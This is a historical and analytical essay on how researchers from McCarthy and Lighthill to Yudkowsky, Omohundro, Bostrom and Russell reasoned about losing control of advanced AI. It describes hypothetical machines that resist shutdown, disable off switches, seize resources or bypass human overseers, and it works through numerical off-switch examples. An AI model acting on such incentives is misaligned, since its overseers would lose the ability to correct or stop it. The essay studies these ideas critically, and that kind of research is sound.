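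He considered it unlikely that robots would develop human-like desires for freedom or power, since somebody would have to deliberately program them in. He thought it would be easier and better to build machines that tell people how to achieve goals within stated constraints. He also thought people could devise adequate safeguards and would understand the consequences of acting on a computer's advice. The effect on human motivation was the hardest thing for him to predict.

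McCarthy's eighth point is harder to reconcile with this confidence. He distinguished two routes to AI. People could come to understand intelligence and then program it, which was the route he favoured and expected to succeed. Or they could build a system that improved itself in ways they didn't understand, which might be dangerous "if done without precautions and understanding". In his example, a designer trains a machine by pressing a button whenever it does well, so the machine learns to do whatever gets the button pressed. The designer hopes it will do this by carrying out the designer's wishes, but it may find that controlling the designer is easier.

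The machine in this example seeks power over one person because that is a good way to get its reward, not because anyone programmed it to want power. McCarthy's earlier reassurance therefore applies only to machines whose goals people choose explicitly. He dismissed the danger for the time being because he considered existing work on self-improving systems too primitive.

He concluded that policy on human-level AI could wait. He argued that by the time people understood intelligence well enough to build it, they would know much more about the results of different policies, and that one of the first questions to ask an intelligent system would be how people should use it. In the nearer term, he expected AI to matter less to society than the home computer terminal and the information services that would come with it. He ended by doubting whether the conference was worth holding, since "we may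 just waste each other's time."

A year later, McCarthy wrote a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), for a discussion that touched on funding from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He again expected machines to do any intellectual task that people can, but faster and more reliably. He also wrote that people could prevent AI from "getting out of hand" if they wanted to. He reasoned that nobody would gain from producing an uncontrollable AI, even in a war, so he considered the technology less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology. The main danger, he thought, was that "the bad guys" might use it successfully. He believed there was little that anyone could or should do yet, because controls should be based on a better understanding of how intelligence works.

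The memorandum is more reassuring than the letter, partly because McCarthy left out the reward button. He argues that nobody gains from an uncontrollable machine. That is a reason not to build one on purpose, but it doesn't rule out building one by accident, and the designer in his own example doesn't intend to build one.

### Why they put it off

Powell calls it disingenuous for the participants to claim that 1972 was too early, and gives two explanations for the delay. Some of them, McCarthy above all, trusted AI to solve the problems that AI would create. Michie's motive was more practical, as he feared for his funding and had to defend his subject.

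The letter supports her first explanation, since McCarthy did propose to ask the machine for advice on policy. His proposal is circular in the same way as Good's, but it was a supplementary argument. In both documents, his main reason for waiting was that people can't design safeguards for a mechanism they don't understand. There is no need to suspect bad faith, because the most admired program of the day conversed slowly about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, and researchers had little to test a safeguard on.

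Powell's case against McCarthy also relies on a remark that it was "too early to speculate", which she takes from the same page of Margaret Boden's book that wrongly says he refused to attend. McCarthy speculated freely in the letter but wanted to postpone policy.

McCarthy's reason for waiting may be sincere but bad, and it fits poorly with the rest of the letter. Arthur Samuel, in his dispute with Wiener, had assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. McCarthy preferred that route but admitted there was another, in which people built the machine before they understood intelligence. He called this second route dangerous, and waiting for a theory of intelligence would not help anyone who was on it. He also thought the breakthrough might come within five years and that machines would then overtake people within one generation of computers. Someone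 who believed all this would at least want a way to tell when self-improving systems had stopped being primitive, but McCarthy did not suggest one.

The funding explanation fits McCarthy less well than Michie, because McCarthy described the field less favourably than someone protecting his budget probably would have. In the memorandum, which concerned a major funder's policy, he called progress in AI theory "disappointingly slow" and said nobody could define a programme likely to produce high intelligence by a given date.

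The dates are consistent with a concealed motive in Michie's case. He drew up his list of threats in April 1971, before the inquiry that put his grants at risk, and added the benefits after the inquiry had begun. But he was also the participant most reluctant to drop the subject. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to arrange a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad, and he also drafted an undergraduate course that covered it. Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others, so lack of interest may explain most of the group's inaction without any concealed motive.

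### The Lighthill report

The threat to Michie's funding came from the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's university science. It was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics with no background in AI, charged the council for thirty-nine days' work. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) finds that the council gave him initial guidance, and traces his criticisms to his belief, held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

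The council published his survey in 1973 with several replies, in a volume usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of two kinds of research: automation for particular purposes, and computer models of the brain and nervous system. He saw little reason to pay for the work in between, which he labelled "Building Robots" and which included most attempts at general problem-solving. His chief technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows too fast for the program to search. Programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Lighthill concluded that researchers were no closer to a general-purpose program, their "coveted long-term goal".

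Respected scientists had told Lighthill in letters that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name them, and he advised readers to compare such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out. He also declined to consider anything beyond the end of the century, because he thought it too uncertain to mention or to guide decisions about research. Anyone who accepted that rule had no reason to plan for superhuman machines, either as a hope or as a danger.

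Michie replied in the same volume that robots were test equipment for theories of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for theories of flight. He also promised economic benefits, including less work for programmers. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" that people might do well to forget. In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution for BBC television (AIAI, University of Edinburgh, *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution*, 2017). Two of his three opponents had been at Lake Como, and the third had written the paper that helped Michie pay for the meeting there.

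McCarthy's notes for the evening, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), open by defining AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their uses and from brains. He developed this defence in his published *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, writing that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed" because he had overlooked the field's own scientific questions. McCarthy also asked whether AI researchers had deserved the attack. He complained that they wrote papers to show off what a program did without explaining how it worked, and asked colleagues who invented general schemes of intelligence to express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

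McCarthy followed his own advice and left machines surpassing people out of the review, though he had made a claim of that kind his first point in both his letter and his memorandum. He was answering a report about other matters, so the omission proves little about his motives, but a historian who had only the review would not have guessed that he held this view.

### The AI winter and the loss of a respectable aim

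An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and lowered ambition in AI research. Many histories date the first one to about 1973 and attribute it largely to Lighthill. According to one of the histories that Muehlhauser collected, Lighthill's report led the British government to end support for AI at all but two universities. American funders had other reasons for caution. A 1966 review found no immediate prospect of machine translation of scientific texts, and the US government then cancelled its translation projects. Congress later required the Defense Department's research agency to favour work with a military purpose.

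Not everyone agrees that there was a winter in the 1970s. Nils Nilsson, a researcher who wrote a history of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Both accounts can be true if the money went to different work. Nilsson wrote that during the 1970s AI turned from general problem-solving to expert systems, programs that hold specialists' knowledge of one narrow subject. The first commercially successful one configured orders for a computer manufacturer and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The shift to expert systems was close to what Lighthill had recommended. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes him as favouring AI as a tool and dismissing "pure" research on it.

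General machine intelligence therefore lost its standing as a research aim, at least in Britain, well before concern about its dangers gained much standing. That concern had briefly been respectable while the aim was still in favour. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the discussion at Lake Como, the mathematician and broadcaster Jacob Bronowski supported the grant, and *Nature* printed Michie's account of it. But Michie could not find anyone willing to continue. After 1973 he was asking for help with the dangers of a machine that Lighthill, the research council's adviser, did not expect in the twentieth century. Powell attributes the failure of the Spetsai plans to a shortage of money and participants and does not blame Lighthill, so Lighthill's influence on them is only a plausible guess.

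The researchers who stopped discussing human-level AI had not necessarily concluded that it was safe or impossible. McCarthy believed neither; he thought it would come at an unknown date and that control could wait. The retreat to expert systems gave him no reason to reconsider putting off control.

### Weizenbaum's attack

The best-known criticism of AI in the 1970s concerned a different danger. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there are things computers ought not to do and kinds of research that people ought not to carry out. RAND's review of the book, *A Computer and Its Man*, summarises this thesis. His objection would stand even if the machines worked perfectly. A University of St Andrews lecture on the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not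 think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed laying landmines on a large scale as a technical alternative. Weizenbaum called this way of thinking the "imperialism of instrumental reason".

He also accused AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", of failing to question their effect on humanity. Powell's archives show that this was unfair to some of them, and that Michie had circulated Weizenbaum's own 1972 article at Lake Como. Both sides worried about programs that nobody understands. But the group had decided to do nothing for the present, which was much of Weizenbaum's complaint.

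McCarthy replied with a hostile review. He took one of the book's main points to be that computers can never reason as powerfully as people, and he warned outsiders that a quarrel over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum called the warning "bizarre and absurd" and said McCarthy had misread him. The book's main point, if it had one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics. Michie's review was also severe, although he had worked harder than anyone else in the field to keep people discussing its social effects. He wrote that scientists who believed, as he did, that reason and technology are on balance forces for good would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy".

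The dispute probably made it harder to raise the concern in McCarthy's letter. Weizenbaum objected to people handing their judgement over to computers, whereas the machine with the reward button takes control from its designer. A researcher who wanted to build AI and feared losing control of it had little in common with Weizenbaum but could easily sound like him to colleagues who had just read an attack on their profession. The two men were still arguing ten years later, when McCarthy published *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986).

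## The arguments that made superintelligence a control problem

Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and John McCarthy had each described how people might lose control of a capable machine, but mostly through examples. They did not say how many kinds of machine would pose this risk, or what design would prevent it. Between 2001 and 2019, a few writers worked on both questions.

### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute to build advanced AI, announced a first draft of his theory of safe AI on a mailing list in April 2001. He had planned a small companion to a longer paper on building AI, but by the time of *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) it was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), applies the term "Friendly AI" to systems that can make real-world plans and that benefit people without harming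 them. The definition has no upper limit, so it also covers machines far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that can make plans may improve itself far past the human level, and do so quickly.
2. Safeguards that rely on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed will then fail, and designers should not count on restraining it by force.
3. What the AI does will therefore depend on its goals.
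4. A goal that leaves out the human purposes behind it can lead to catastrophe.
5. So designers must give the AI those purposes too, before it becomes superintelligent.

His example for step 4 was the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". Somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. A person who asks for a proof wants someone to be alive to read it, but a machine whose only final goal is the proof lacks that context. Yudkowsky thought programmers would have to show "sheer gibbering stupidity" to build such a machine.

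He also noticed that some subgoals are useful for many different final goals, and called them convergent. For example, a machine with almost any lasting goal is helped by having a capable agent with the same goal in the future, and surviving is a simple way to ensure that. He wanted designers to avoid some convergent subgoals, including protecting the machine's current goals from change and turning human bodies into computing material. But he concluded that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a subgoal cannot override the final goal it serves, so a friendly machine would not take people apart if doing so defeated its purpose.

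This reply works only if the final goal is already right. To allow for mistakes in that goal, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to treat its written goals as an imperfect account of what it should do, and to try to keep them correct rather than keep them as written. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley later built a mathematical model on a similar idea.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Burden and colleagues report that Yudkowsky now considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he divided the problem into three tasks. He thought that keeping a goal stable while the machine rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing something good for the machine to do was harder, and finding any way to specify a goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity was hardest. A machine that people reward with a button, as in McCarthy's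 letter, might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward, and one that learned to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way to choose what the machine should do, which he considered a task of middling difficulty. He argued that what people ask for can differ from what they want. Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred should consider what he would have chosen if he had known. People also have desires that they would disown, such as a wish to kill someone they hate. A superintelligence that only obeyed orders would act on these errors and desires. Yudkowsky concluded that it should instead act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were better people by our own standards and had developed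 further together, and only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

Under his proposal, the machine would consider how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop or call a programmer.

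Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, gave a reason to prefer something like Yudkowsky's proposal to a fixed list of values. If the ancient Greeks had programmed their values into machines that then ran the world, slavery might have become permanent, and people today presumably make moral mistakes too. But Burden and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky left many questions open, including how much agreement is enough. The proposal is also circular, as Good's and McCarthy's were, because it requires a machine that people can already trust to work out their wishes correctly. Yudkowsky at least recognised this. He treated the design of a trustworthy machine as a separate problem and said that unless it was solved, nobody's intentions for the machine would matter.

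### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro arrived at a list much like Yudkowsky's convergent subgoals, but was more alarmed by it. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) he called them "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the argument in March 2008 at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), begins with a robot that plays chess. Omohundro told the audience that unless someone designed it very carefully, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He reasoned as follows:

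1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. If its preferences do not fit a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, it can waste resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles.
3. A system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove such weaknesses, so it will come to act as if it maximised expected utility.
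4. With almost any utility function, it will expect to score lower if someone switches it off, changes the function or denies it resources.
5. So it will resist all three unless its designers prevent this.

These premises do not include a desire for power or survival, so the argument also counters McCarthy's reassurance that robots would be unlikely to want power unless programmed to.

A small calculation shows how step 4 works. Suppose a machine earns 1 point a day for 10 days, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off at the start. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it disables the switch and loses 0.5 points by doing so, its score is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points. A machine that chooses the higher expected score will disable the switch, and would do so whenever it loses less than 2 points by disabling it.

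The result depends on the machine counting points from future days, having some model of the switch, being able to disable it, and facing no further penalty for doing so. If it counted only the first day's point, it would leave the switch alone, because that would be worth 0.8 and disabling it 0.5. The calculation also treats a human pressing the switch as a chance event, like a power cut, and not as evidence about whether the work was worth doing.

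Designers might try compensating the machine for the points it loses by being switched off. If it gets 9 points when switched off, leaving the switch alone is worth 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8 points, more than the 9.5 for disabling it, and the machine still does better by working than by getting itself switched off. But the right compensation depends on how many points the machine can expect from its work. If the work came to be worth 15 points in total, the machine would again do better by disabling the switch, with 14.5 points instead of 13.8. If the work were worth only 5, the machine would gain by getting someone to press the switch.

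Nate Soares and colleagues found a more general version of this difficulty in 2015. As Burden and colleagues describe it, a machine resists shutdown if its designers give shutdown too little value and provokes shutdown if they give it too much. Even a machine that is indifferent to shutdown has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go very well. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to keep the shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when doing so sets back their other goals.

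### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom separated the claim about what goals a superintelligence could have from the claim about what it would do to achieve them.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The argument rests mainly on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. It also assumes that such skill can serve any goal, so a superintelligence could care only about calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom allowed minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

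Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reply to people who expect a more intelligent machine to be wiser or kinder. It is compatible with the existence of moral truths, and even with the claim that anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, because a machine might be excellent at planning and still be unable to grasp them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that plenty of intelligent people behave badly. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It does not establish how likely engineers are to end up with an indifferent machine when they are trying to build a benevolent one.

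Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a more careful version of Omohundro's argument. It holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Even a modest goal might lead a machine to seek resources without limit. A machine whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using resources to check the count if it had nothing better to do and more checking had no downside that mattered to it.

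Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. He also rejected part of Omohundro's reasoning. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, it has little reason to remove every inconsistency. Bostrom's thesis therefore holds even if step 3 of Omohundro's argument fails. The thesis still has limits, since an agent that faces equally powerful rivals, or lacks inexpensive technology, may not benefit from grabbing resources.

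Bostrom concluded from the two theses together that nobody can assume a superintelligence will share human values, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal will leave people alone. A superintelligence with the goal of calculating the decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that served its goal. If it came to expect that it could calculate more decimals in a world without people, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". This conditional warning is weaker than a prediction. To argue that catastrophe is probable, one also has to argue that engineers are likely to give the machine the wrong goal and that nobody will be able to correct it in time.

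### Russell's case and the off-switch game

Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, argued that the risk comes from the way his field designs machines. Neth (2025) sets out the problem and Russell's proposed solution in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Engineers usually train an AI agent to optimise a fixed reward function, but people cannot write down everything they care about, so the function will leave something out. A capable machine can then do harm by optimising the incomplete function, and it has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. Russell called this off-switch problem the core of the problem of control. He concluded in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are.

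He and three colleagues had already studied a simple case. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) describes a robot that can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot tries to maximise value for the human but does not know how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot therefore gains 0.4 over acting at once by not disabling the switch and letting her decide.

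In the earlier example, the machine lost points whenever someone switched it off. Here the robot can learn from the human's decision, because she presses the switch only when its action would have been bad. The result holds only if the robot wants what the human wants, is unsure what that is, and believes that she knows. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one, that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse. Neth traces a proof of the older theorem to a 1967 paper by Good, who also coined the term "intelligence explosion."

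### When the human errs

The robot's incentive to wait shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she misjudges good and bad actions alike with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e*, or 0.6 − *e*, so the robot does better by acting at once if she is wrong more than 40% of the time. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, it bypasses her once her error rate exceeds 10%. In this simple case, the robot defers only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

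Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out a more realistic case, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake and the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] is how strongly, on average, the human's approval rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when Δ is positive. Greater uncertainty favors waiting, as does a human whose decisions track what is good for her. The paper's example of a case where the robot should not wait is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

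A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want is useless. In the paper's simulations, raising the robot's uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made it more likely to wait but less valuable, and its value fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

The toddler example may not reassure people who worry about superintelligence, since compared with such a machine every adult might be like the toddler. Proponents can reply that a machine that is certain of people's preferences, and right about them, does not need an off switch. But people want the switch in case the machine is certain and wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in the machine's model of rewards can cause this, and recommends safeguards that rely on only one small,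 verified part of the system working correctly. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this behaviour is a feature or a bug. It also describes two other approaches: making machines indifferent to shutdown, and building them to behave as if it will never happen.

Even if the human never errs, a robot may do better not to ask. Neth imagines a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. But Neth points out that the robot might mishear her answer. On these figures, about a 1.3% chance of confusing yes with no would make asking the worse choice. Neth also argues that the theorem about free information assumes an agent that is certain it will always update its beliefs perfectly, which no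 physical machine can guarantee.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the authors, studied an assistant and a human who know different things. The human wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, while the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

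| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and waits only when the code is for the new version. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares, and she is better off for it. This makes oversight harder because she may be unable to tell this assistant from one that bypasses her for a bad reason. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

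The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by waiting. In the example with values of +1 and −1, the robot would act at once if the loss from waiting exceeded 0.4. That loss is especially large for machines as fast as the ones Wiener feared. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged themselves. If the machine can learn people's preferences in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

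### Objections and replies

Many critics deny that real AI systems are agents of the kind these arguments describe. Burden and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require maximising a utility function, since humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximise one. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected utility. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves its programmers let it search, so more computing power would not make it resist being unplugged.

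The blog post is right about ordinary chess programs, but it does not refute Omohundro's argument about a system that plans actions in the world, because such a system can consider the possibility of being unplugged. Bostrom's criticism makes it harder to defend Omohundro's further claim that self-improving systems will turn themselves into maximisers. The danger does not require a perfect maximiser, though. A system that usually picks the plan with the better long-term result will usually choose 9.5 points over 8. If some designs never plan that way, Omohundro was wrong to extend the conclusion to AI "of any design". Only observation can show how many real systems plan that way.

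Intelligence is also probably not a single quantity. Bostrom pictures it as an axis on a graph, but a system that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at judging people has no obvious place on that axis. An intelligence explosion also requires AI to get better at designing AI, which it could do without improving at every other skill. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute is now called, accepts part of this objection. It expects weak AI to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman abilities. But it replies that nothing limits AI to the human level in any ability, and that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, because a machine needs to outdo people only at the skills that matter for escaping control. But this also makes it harder to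 predict when a machine will become dangerous, which could happen well before it meets anyone's definition of superintelligence.

Other critics expect AI to improve slowly enough for people to find and fix problems as they arise. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replies that nobody knows how fast it will improve, so people should prepare for the worst case. This uncertainty justifies some preparation but does not make the worst case likely. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give a reason to expect rapid improvement. If computers keep getting cheaper before anyone discovers the software for general intelligence, there will be enough hardware to run a huge number of copies as soon as someone does. MIRI points to the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has fixed rules and a program can practise against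 itself millions of times, while many real tasks need slow experiments.

Slow growth would not change the 8 and 9.5 in the calculation, but it would give people more chances to notice a machine disabling its switch while it was still weak enough to correct. In 2001 Yudkowsky himself expected many harmless errors in the laboratory before a disastrous one. The benefit depends on whether developers would stop to fix the problems they found, and competition gives them a reason to press on.

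### What the dates suggest

Yudkowsky had described convergent subgoals by 2001, and Omohundro had given a general argument for them by 2008. Bostrom's papers and book made the case clearer and answered more objections, but the central reasoning was already available. If the arguments alone had persuaded AI researchers, their views should have begun to change soon after the arguments appeared.

Omohundro had expected people to agree that there was a problem and start designing safe systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalls that some audience members instead stood up, red in the face, and screamed things like "economics doesn't describe intelligence". In 2009 a panel of the main American AI association reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and fears about loss of control. According to its report, which Yampolskiy quotes, the experts were sceptical overall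 about both. So at least some leading researchers had considered the subject. In 2014 Muehlhauser and Bostrom named only two institutes as working most directly on the problem, and each man ran one of them.

The arguments also reached AI researchers in other ways. Russell's textbook, written with Peter Norvig, discusses Yudkowsky's proposal in a passage quoted in a 2013 archived copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* article. Still, most of Field's respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

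Yampolskiy blames such neglect on ignorance of the literature, wishful thinking and researchers' financial interest in developing AI, and compares sceptics to people who deny climate change. The comparison is unfair for the period before 2014, when the case for AI risk rested on arguments about machines that did not exist rather than on measurements like those climate scientists had. The consensus he appeals to is also largely among people who study AI safety. A researcher in 2008 could accept every step of the chess-robot argument and still reasonably expect nobody to build such a robot for decades.

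The form of the arguments may have mattered too. Yudkowsky published a nearly book-length text through his own institute, with its own vocabulary and little that an AI researcher could test. The off-switch game gave researchers a model they could extend or break, and they have done both for a decade. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalised it within a year, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the human is fallible, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, two funders concerned about AI risk, supported the researchers who devised the game, so its success does not show how far the arguments would have spread without that funding.

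## Organisations, money and the community that formed around the risk

The two funders of the off-switch game came out of a small circle of people that had discussed superintelligence since the 1990s. By 2025 that circle had grown into a field with about a thousand paid workers. Records of its growth help show whether leading AI researchers became concerned because money was available or the money followed their concern.

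### From a mailing list to research institutes

Transhumanists want people to use technology to extend their lives and enlarge their minds. In the 1990s some of the most ambitious transhumanists talked on an email list called Extropians. Nick Bostrom was writing to it by 1996, as a postgraduate at the London School of Economics. One of his emails later became notorious because it contained a racist slur and the claim that white people were more intelligent than black people. Grba complains in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that Bostrom's 2023 apology did not withdraw that claim. Email lists cost almost nothing, so at this stage the ideas could spread without donors. Yudkowsky announced his theory of Friendly AI on one in 2001.

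*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) includes a chronology of the main institutions that followed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with superintelligence as its flagship topic. In 2006 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started an annual Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. People who longed for superintelligence and people who feared it then spoke at the same events and used the same terms.

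The enthusiasts and the people most worried about AI separated over the next few years. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started Singularity University to get fast-improving technologies into use sooner, with Google, Cisco and Nokia among its corporate founders. In December 2012 the university took over the summit and the Singularity Institute's brand. The following month the institute dropped "singularity" from its name and became MIRI.

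The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was also founded in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. Rees evidently took the danger seriously but did not much admire the people who had made it famous, since he had placed Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". None of the founders at Oxford or Cambridge was an AI researcher.

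### The AAAI panel

AI researchers held their own review in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel to consider the field's long-term effects, including the prospect that machines would surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

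The panel met at Asilomar, in California, in February 2009. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote that novels, films and futurists had encouraged the fear of losing control. Panel members were sceptical, and those who had studied the question suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and drawing attention to nearer problems. But they also thought it would be valuable to study how to check the range of things a complex system might do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could work out how likely each version was.

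Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, soon after agreeing to a moratorium on the research. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for that association, but they stressed that the biologists had needed to act quickly because they had suddenly gained the ability to modify genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

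Some members felt that urgency was growing among non-experts as the panel met, and Horvitz and Selman cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* as an example. The singularity movement therefore probably helped put loss of control on a professional association's agenda, though it had not persuaded the professionals.

### What changed by 2014

About five years after the panel, Selman looked back on it in *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website. He recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers.

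Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning that assumed someone would give the machine a description of its surroundings. Once machines began to see and hear, researchers could use all these methods in the real world. He also mentioned commercial interest on a scale the field had never seen.

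He didn't mention grants or philosophy in his explanation. As the panel's co-chair, he was well placed to compare the two moments, but he didn't say how many researchers had changed their minds. If he was speaking to people who already worried about AI, he may have overstated how many of his colleagues agreed with them. He also saw no consensus on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder. He preferred to add safeguards, such as separate AI modules to monitor a running system.

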